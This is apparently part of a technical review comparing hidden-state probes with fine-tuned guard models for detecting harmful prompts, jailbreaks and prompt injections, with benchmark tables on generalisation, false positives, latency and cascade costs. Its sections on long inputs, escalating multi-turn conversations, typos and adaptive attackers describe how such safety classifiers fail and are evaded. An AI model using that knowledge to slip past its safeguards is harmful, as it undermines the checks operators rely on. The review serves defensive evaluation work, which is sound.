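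Another approach is to give the classifier head very few inputs. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a classifier with seven, which summarise how a prompt's hidden state changes from layer to layer. Its F1 score fell by 4 to 8 points on new datasets. This was a smaller relative drop than its two baselines had, but this approach, like the previous one, still needs to be tested on unseen data.

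### Released guards at the same false-positive rate

A drop on new data is less damning if the alternatives do worse on the same data. Fomin compared the Llama 3.1 8B probe with three of them: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a fine-tuned classifier with 86 million parameters that detects jailbreaks and injections; Llama Guard 3 8B; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. The probe never trained on the dataset it was classifying. For each comparison, Fomin set its threshold to match the other system's false-positive rate on the benign datasets. The other columns give the percentage of attacks caught:

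| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Agentic attacks | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100 |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
| Prompted Llama | 4.4% | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
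| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

At the two higher false-positive rates, the probe does much better on indirect injections and on agentic attacks, in which the injection arrives in the result of a tool call. The two guards have no agentic score because their input formats don't support tool definitions. Llama Guard 3 is far better than the probe on plain harmful requests, the task its developers trained it for. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe does worse than Prompt Guard on everything except harmful requests, so it loses its advantage at the low rates that busy services need.

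These results partly answer the criticism of probes. A head that loses accuracy on new datasets can still be the best available detector for a kind of attack that released guards were not built to catch. SIREN's lead on reasoning traces it was not trained on supports the same conclusion for harmful content. But some of the leads are fragile. With the default threshold, the head caught between 0% and 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks depending on the backbone, and a head on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caught only 28.7%. The prompted judge may also have been a weak baseline. In a separate test on indirect injections, it caught between 11% and 93% depending on the wording of its instructions, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of benign texts. The best usable version caught 46.0% with 3.5% false positives, while the probe caught 68.2% with 3.4%.

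### Vocabulary, phrasing and "False Sense of Security"

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows that a head has learned something specific to its training datasets, but does not identify what it learned. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that heads mostly learn the phrasing and vocabulary of harmful prompts.

Researchers trained linear classifiers on the last token's hidden state from the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier was trained on one harmful dataset and one benign dataset, with at most 500 texts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on other texts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained classifiers on benign instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTails, and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench. The classifier on Llama 3.1 8B caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. The classifier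 on the larger 70-billion-parameter version caught less, at 16.7% and 13.0%.

A naive Bayes model, a much simpler classifier, did nearly as well in the original test. It estimates how likely each word or short word sequence is in harmful and benign texts and multiplies the probabilities. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. A probe's 98% accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond words.

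Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The correct label for a cleaned prompt is benign. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing as well. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

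| Backbone | Original AdvBench (harmful) | Cleaned (benign) | Cleaned and paraphrased (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the cleaned prompts as harmful but very few of the paraphrased ones, except on Gemma. Since both versions are harmless, the probes must have been responding to how the prompts were written. They also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

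The experiment is convincing about these probes, but it overstates the problem for probes in general. With only one harmful and one benign source, nothing in the training data penalises a probe for learning the difference in style. Fomin's probe on the same Llama model was trained on many sources and did better on both AdvBench and HarmBench, even though each dataset was left out of training when it was tested. Related training data explains some of that success, since accuracy on the two datasets together fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left out both at once.

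The cleaned prompts are also strange. GPT-4o's instructions asked for harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some prompts may have been flagged because their wording was odd, and paraphrasing probably made them more natural as well as changing their structure.

Wang and colleagues found that the same models, when asked whether a prompt was safe, were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench and two benign datasets. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this ability. However, they did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest in this comparison, where matching familiar words would not have been enough.

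XSTest allows a fairer comparison between probes and word counts because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models, each time holding out a whole group of related safe and unsafe prompts for testing. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728. So the probes use information that a word count misses.

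The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains benign prompts that sound harmful and a control set of toxic ones. After training on all 450 XSTest prompts, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than an attention probe at detecting high-stakes conversations from new sources. But on some popular tasks, word counts are almost enough. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word and word-pair counts on toxicity and jailbreak data.

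### Full training does not cure it

Training the backbone might seem to solve the problem, since the whole network can then adapt to the concept of harm. The 400-million-parameter classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0 suggest otherwise. The team compared them with Ministral 3, the 8B model that had written the training reasons, which here had only an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The first three columns give balanced accuracy, and the last two give the percentage of OR-Bench prompts flagged:

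| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Benign prompts flagged | Toxic prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder with a head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder that writes a verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder that writes a verdict, then a reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
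| Prompted 8B model | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every trained model matches or beats the prompted 8B model on data like its own training data. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts include adversarial rewrites, all eight trained versions score 8 to 23 points lower than the prompted model. They also flag 27% to 66% of the benign prompts that look harmful, while the prompted model flags 2% to 3% and catches more of the toxic prompts than any trained version.

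A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the trained models with heads are also worse at ranking toxic prompts above benign ones. They flag 11 to 33 times as many benign OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model does when their thresholds are set to catch as many toxic ones. With LoRA, training on a written reason more than halved the share of benign prompts flagged and increased the share of toxic prompts caught.

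The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The 8B model is about 20 times larger and may have seen the test data in pretraining, and the study includes no frozen backbone with a trained head. The study's training data also contain repeated unsafe prompts, which may have caused the classifiers to over-flag. The study does show that updating every weight, or generating the verdict as text, is not enough to prevent over-flagging.

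Frozen probes have the same weakness. At their default thresholds, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a difficult subset of OR-Bench's benign prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

The false positive rate also depends on the backbone and the subject. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested LADE, a detector that uses hidden states, on benign questions from sensitive fields. On Llama 3 8B, LADE flagged none of the 750 security prompts and 3.9% of the 1,000 health questions. On Mistral 7B, it flagged 10.1% of the security prompts and 12.8% of the health questions.

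Some fully trained guards flag few safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports 5.4% for Llama Guard and 2.5% for Prompt Guard, but 22% for another detector, SelfDefend. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard trained on WildGuardMix flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

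Narrow fine-tuning can make a guard model flag more safe prompts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before a round of such fine-tuning with LoRA and 37.3% afterwards. It flagged 13.3% when the training data also included harmless prompts with harm-related words and the training used distillation on the two verdict tokens.

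A guard can also have a low false-positive rate because it flags few prompts of any kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Generative guards can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B did much worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks.

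### A short test plan

A developer can run four checks before trusting a head, and the same checks apply to a fine-tuned guard:

1. **Held-out datasets.** Leave out each training dataset in turn and look at the worst results as well as the average. Where possible, pair each harmful dataset with benign texts in the same format, such as harmless emails for email attacks. Keep a labelled sample of the service's own traffic out of training altogether.
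2. **A word-count baseline.** Train a logistic regression on word or character counts, using the same training and test texts as the head. If the head is barely better, the test can't show that the backbone contributes anything useful.
3. **Harmful-looking benign prompts.** Use OR-Bench and harmless questions from the service's own subject area, such as medicine or security. XSTest is useful for finding particular mistakes but too small to separate classifiers that differ by a few points.
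4. **A fixed false-positive rate.** Choose the threshold on benign traffic, keep it unchanged for every test set, and report both the true-positive rate and the actual false-positive rate on each. When Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. AUROC can hide such losses. In an experiment by David and colleagues, about three small typing errors per message lowered a linear probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

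## Long inputs, multi-turn conversations and hostile users

Live traffic differs from public benchmarks in length and structure as well as subject. Users paste in entire codebases or talk for dozens of turns, and a few deliberately try to get past the classifier. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes trained mostly on short prompts work on such inputs. The probes were trained to detect cyberattack requests from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify the same inputs, but not with a fine-tuned guard model.

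### Training and test data in the Gemini study

The team trained its main probes on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The training data also included hard negatives, which are benign security questions that resemble attacks, but the published counts don't list them separately.

Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and machine-generated attacks appeared only in the test data. The long benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly source code surrounding an ordinary coding request. The long attacks contain a harmful request surrounded by similar code. The team discarded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

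Some of the test sets are small. There are 33,132 short ordinary prompts, but the reported percentages imply only 231 long attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 benign multi-turn conversations.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The second column shows whether the probes' training data included that type of input. The overall error is a weighted average, with the same weights the team used to choose thresholds, so false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

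| Type of error | In training? | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | Yes | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short hard negatives flagged | Yes | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | No | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Yes | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
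| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | No | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Machine-generated attacks missed | No | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Overall weighted error | | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

### Long inputs

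The mean-pooled linear probe missed 229 of the 231 long attacks, and the attention probe missed 203. Both missed fewer than 14% of the short attacks, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would not have seen the problem. The probes missed long attacks because they average over the whole text, which dilutes the signal from the attack.

A moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts, far too many for a live service. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár's team selected for its further experiments, missed 3.0% and flagged 1.2%.

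Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, and its overall error of 2.38% was slightly lower than the rolling probe's 2.64%. But training took 22 times the computing resources, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. Changing the pooling rule gives most of the benefit with a small fraction of those resources.

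The team also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design had an overall error of 2.53%. It was trained only on short prompts, but the score that guided the search included some long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that short training data is enough.

Fine-tuned guards also miss more harmful text in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful texts surrounded by neutral Wikipedia passages. On average, the guards caught 76.0% of the harmful texts in inputs of about 250 words and 25.1% in inputs of about 32,000 words. When copies of the harmful text filled the same length instead, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so dilution explains most of the loss and length itself explains the rest.

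The guards differed a good deal:

| Guard | Harm caught at 250 words | Harm caught at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's result partly reflects formatting failures. At 32,000 words, about 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format, and the researchers counted those as errors. Only generative guards can fail this way, because a classifier head always returns a number.

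When Chen and colleagues examined six of the guards more closely, they found that the token that decides the verdict paid only a third to a fifth as much attention to the harmful passage in the longest inputs as in the shortest. An attention probe fails on long texts in much the same way. Splitting the input into chunks and checking each one, with settings chosen by length, raised the six guards' average score by 22% across five benchmarks. But checking more chunks also creates more chances for a false alarm.

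The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because the Gemini prompts were many times longer and had a different subject. Together, the studies suggest that long inputs are a problem for any classifier developed on short text. Among the prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

### Whether the probes beat the prompted models

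In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts their statement that one of their probes, a rolling attention probe with MultiMax pooling applied at test time, outperforms all the language models.

The order depends on the weights. An appendix gives results with missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5, and there the selected probe comes out ahead of both models:

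| Classifier | Overall error, missed attacks weighted 5 | Overall error, missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |

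The probes gain from the change because the team can reset each probe's threshold to suit the new weights, while a prompted model's verdicts stay the same. But the new thresholds also let more attacks through. The selected probe missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6%. The team abandoned this weighting because the miss rates were so high.

The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the paper must combine its test data in some other way. Flash still ranks first in this calculation.

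These gaps between the leading classifiers are all uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. A probe's error bar reflects how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 seeds and picked the best, while Flash's reflects the limited size of the test set. In resampling tests, the selected probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a well-designed probe comes close to a prompted Gemini model on this task, while a badly pooled one falls well short.

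### Conversations that escalate

A conversation can lead to harm even if none of its messages looks harmful alone, so a classifier that judges one message at a time cannot detect such harm. One that judges the whole conversation has to distinguish an escalating attack from a legitimate conversation that also becomes more specific, such as one with a security student working through a topic.

In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 20.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.5% for Flash. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, so a larger set might help. The linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4%, but it flagged 46 of the 61 benign conversations. Flash flagged 12 and the selected probe flagged 7, a difference too small to conclude much from.

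Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found one reason why heads struggle. The Microsoft team trained small neural networks on the hidden states of two versions of Llama 3 8B, using only single-turn exchanges. The networks were over 99% accurate on new single-turn exchanges. The team then took five conversations in which a user had gradually led the model to write something harmful. They kept the final reply fixed and varied how many earlier turns the model processed before it.

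With more earlier turns, the networks tended to classify fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. In four of the five conversations, adding a single earlier turn caused a sharp drop. A harmless-looking history can therefore lead a head to classify a harmful reply as benign. Five conversations is a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may be detecting some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text, but a deployed head could miss harmful replies in either case.

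One proposed remedy is to give the head the change between turns as well as the current state. The detector in *NeuroFilter* (2026) subtracts the hidden state after the previous turn from the state after the current one, which can reveal a conversation's drift even if each prompt is harmless.

In multi-turn conversations, how the classifier combines turns can matter as much as pooling does for long texts. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) converts each turn into a vector with a small embedding model and compares ways of combining the vectors. On 14,038 conversations, averaging them caught 75.6% of attacks with 4.6% false positives. A small network that uses attention across turns and can also look up individual words caught 92.1% with 2.8% false positives.

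The same test included large prompted models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 78.3% with 5.8% false positives, and a Llama 3.3 70B model that saw only the last four turns caught 36.2%. The trained detector had a large advantage, however, because Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, trained it on 98,626 conversations that covered many of the same attack strategies as the test. They also fine-tuned the embedding model, so the 92.1% does not measure how well a frozen one could do.

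Guard models also vary widely in performance on multi-turn conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B both had an AUROC of about 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, Llama Guard scored 0.695, and a small detector trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.919.

Synthetic benign conversations can also be misleading. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector based on a model's gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 with synthetic benign conversations and 0.76 with real ones from WildChat. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, it flagged more than 90% of the real benign conversations. A developer should therefore set the threshold for any multi-turn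 classifier on real conversations.

### Deliberate evasion

All the tests so far use fixed inputs. A hostile user can try again after each failure, so accuracy on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well a classifier withstands attack.

The classifiers rank differently on the Gemini study's two evasion tests. On 17,108 prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4%, Flash 8.7% and Pro 10.6%. On 431 attacks generated by another Gemini model, the selected probe missed 42.5%, Flash 20.7% and Pro 33.9%. The rolling probe with MultiMax missed 23.0% of the generated attacks, so pooling affects the miss rate on this test too.

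The 42.5% figure probably understates the risk. The attacking model had one try per request and got no feedback from the classifier, whereas a persistent person could keep trying and learn from the classifier's responses. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Other activation-based detectors have the same weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers got around such defences by targeting them.

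The most extensive human testing is Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues offered people bounties of up to $35,000 to get a protected Claude model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed, by a scoring rubric, as those of a model without safeguards. They report the results for four versions of the defence:

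| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two fine-tuned classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Linear probe, then a fine-tuned classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

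Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. For the third version, the zero in the last column covers only the bounty programme. Experts working outside the programme found attacks that worked across all the questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final version has the lowest rate, but a single discovery is very little evidence. If the final version were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the third version's rate, the expected number would be 1.7, so finding one is unremarkable. The team also changed the bounty rules, half of the questions and the protected model during the testing.

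This record also comes from a combination of classifiers, and nobody in this programme attacked the probe alone. The probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision uses both scores.

Cunningham's team compared the probe with fine-tuned classifiers on the 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts mentioned earlier, with all thresholds set to the same flag rate on WildChat. The probe let through fewer successful attacks than the smaller fine-tuned classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other,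 so the probe more often caught attacks the Haiku classifier missed. This is a good reason to use both kinds together against hostile users. However, the attempts were collected beforehand, so attackers could not adapt them to the probe.

Mishra and colleagues also ran heads and a guard on the same fixed prompts. One test pairs harmful and harmless requests that share the same jailbreak wording. They scored each classifier by adding the share of harmful prompts it missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged, so a coin flip would score 1.0. Latent Guard at its published threshold scored between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the backbone. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50, which is better but still far from reliable. Overall, the study found that linear probes on hidden states did no better than sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples.

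Few studies directly test whether a frozen head or a fine-tuned guard is harder to evade when attackers put equal effort into each. Besides meeting the conditions for a fair comparison listed earlier, such a test would need to set both classifiers to the same false-positive rate and use equally skilled attackers with the same hours, rewards and feedback. Researchers would also need to specify what the attackers can see, because attackers can study an openly released guard or backbone in private, while users of a closed service see only whether it blocks them.

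## Cost, latency and two-stage systems

Combining a probe with a fine-tuned classifier, as Anthropic did, can also save a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A head on frozen vectors can add almost no computation, but only if the chatbot already computes those vectors.

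### What one verdict costs

The cost of a verdict has up to four parts:

- **Processing the input.** The backbone works on all the tokens of the text in parallel.
- **Decoding the answer.** Each extra token of a written verdict takes another pass through the network.
- **Applying the head.** A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per vector entry.
- **Network time.** If the classifier runs on another company's servers, the text has to travel there and the result has to travel back.

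A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, leaving aside the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. For a request of 1,000 tokens, this gives:

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Processing the request with an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 trillion |
| Decoding a 13-token verdict with the same model | 0.2 trillion |
| Processing the request with a 400-million-parameter encoder | 0.8 trillion |
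| Applying a linear probe to all 1,000 token vectors | 8 million |

If the protected chatbot is the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on its hidden states avoids almost all the computation of a separate guard. If the operator runs that model only to supply vectors for the probe, the probe saves about 1% of the computation, because it eliminates only the decoding. Freezing the weights doesn't change these savings, since fine-tuned weights take just as much computation to run.

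A probe that uses every layer still takes very little compute. In an example from Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 entries each. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

### Measured latencies

Decoding takes few operations but a lot of time, because the model generates tokens one at a time and the hardware must reload the model's weights for each one. Jiao and Anderson measured this with three systems of the same size, sending them agent trajectories one at a time. They do not name the hardware.

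| System | Tokens decoded | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B | 0 | 40 ms |
| AgentDoG-4B | 2 | 53 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 13.2 on average | 215 ms |

TACIT's head takes less than a millisecond, so processing the trajectory accounts for nearly all of the 40 ms. A guard produces its first output token in the pass over the input, after which AgentDoG needs one more pass and Qwen3Guard about 12. Each guard's extra time over TACIT is roughly 13 or 14 ms per additional pass. A guard that stopped after its first token and used the probability of "unsafe" as its score should therefore take about as long as TACIT, so the fivefold gap is more a reason to avoid long verdicts than to avoid generative guards.

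Using a head that reads an intermediate layer can also save compute, because the later layers don't need to run. TACIT's probe on Qwen3-4B uses layer 22 of 36, so an operator who runs the backbone only for the probe could delete the 14 layers above it. Jiao and Anderson expect this to save about 39% of the forward pass. Restricting the multi-layer version of the probe to the same depth lowers its macro-F1 from 86.2 to 85.3.

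None of these timings covers a head that shares the chatbot's own pass. Llorente-Saguer found that a linear head added 4 ms to a pass that was already happening and took 26 ms when it needed its own. Separate guards took 50 ms (WildGuard), 74 ms (Llama Guard 3) and 90 ms (ShieldGemma). The guards ran on a desktop RTX 3090, while the head ran on a slower laptop RTX 3070 and used backbones much smaller than the guards. The comparison between 4 and 26 ms is more reliable because the hardware is the same.

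A separate guard always uses more computation, but it doesn't always make the user wait longer, because it can check a prompt in parallel with the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a suffix question or a retrained last layer is more likely to delay the reply, because both add work to the large model. For checking responses, a probe has the advantage because it can score each token as the chatbot produces it, while a separate classifier is always at least one pass behind.

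LionGuard 2 has a tiny classifier head, but it must first send every text to OpenAI's embedding service. On an ordinary internet connection, that round trip can easily take longer than running a small model locally.

### Guards are getting faster

The slowest guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, for example, generates about 270 tokens of explanation per check. Two guards from 2026 are also trained on written reasoning but don't generate it during a check. Instead, they use a few steps of latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a word.

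In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages. The resulting guard, CoLaGuard, always takes six latent steps. It matched GuardReasoner's macro-F1 while running 12.9 times faster and using 22.4 times fewer tokens.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, let the number of steps vary. After each step their guard estimates the probability that its reasoning is complete, and it stops once that probability passes a threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version averages only 1.6 steps. The times below are per input, with inputs processed in batches of eight:

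| Guard | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 425 ms | 622 ms | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD | 27 ms | 49 ms | 57 ms |

REALGUARD's mean F1 over three tasks (harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses) was also 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than GuardReasoner's. Models trained from the same starting point on labels alone scored 1.2 to 2.1 points lower than REALGUARD, so the reasoning does seem to help. If an operator needs to justify a block, a separate 1-billion-parameter model can write an explanation in about 0.2 seconds, but a linear probe provides nothing comparable.

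These guards are faster than other reasoning guards but slower than some other guards. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 8B took 29 ms, about half as long as REALGUARD at that size, but its F1 on requests was 68.8, compared with 82.8 for REALGUARD. Some of that gap probably comes from training data, since REALGUARD's training set draws on WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, all of which also supply test sets.

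Latencies from different papers are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3 was slower than WildGuard in Llorente-Saguer's test (74 ms against 50 ms) but faster here (29 ms against 74 ms). Qwen3Guard-4B took 215 ms on agent trajectories processed one at a time and 54 ms in batches of eight, with about the same number of output tokens. An operator should time the candidates on its own hardware, with its own text lengths and batch sizes.

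Small encoders trained in full are another alternative that needs little computation. By the 2N rule, the 400-million-parameter encoder that Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned needs a twentieth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter backbone, and Prompt Guard 2 needs about a ninetieth. In the tests on new data described earlier, each beat a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model on some tasks but not all. For an operator who can't reuse a chatbot's hidden states, an encoder like these may perform better than a head on a large frozen model and use less computation.

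### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade uses a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only suspicious inputs to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs C₁ per input, the expensive one costs C₂, and the cheap one escalates a share f of inputs, the average cost is:

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Because harmful requests are rare, f is nearly the same as the cheap classifier's false-positive rate. Take a probe that costs 0.1% as much as running the chatbot, a classifier that costs 25%, and an escalation rate of 5%. Then:

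C = 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%

This is about one eighteenth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every input. The 25% and the 0.1% come from Cunningham and colleagues, who chose the 0.1% for illustration because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret. A probe probably uses far less compute than that, but a lower figure would barely change the total, because the escalated inputs account for 1.25 of the 1.35 points.

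A probe with a 5% false-positive rate would be useless for blocking users directly, because it would refuse 50,000 of every million benign requests. In a cascade, those requests only take slightly longer while a larger classifier checks them. The probe's threshold can therefore be low enough to catch nearly all attacks. Any attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the larger classifier, so if the probe misses 3% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 3%.

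With the larger classifier still at 25%, the total cost depends on the choice of first stage as follows:

| First stage | Its own cost | Total, 1% escalated | Total, 5% escalated | Total, 20% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1.35% | 5.1% |
| Small fine-tuned model | 2% | 2.25% | 3.25% | 7.0% |
| Probe with a suffix question | 3% | 3.25% | 4.25% | 8.0% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 9.25% |

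A retrained layer is more accurate than a probe, but to offset its added cost here, it would have to lower the escalation rate by about 17 percentage points. That is impossible if the probe's escalation rate is only 5%.

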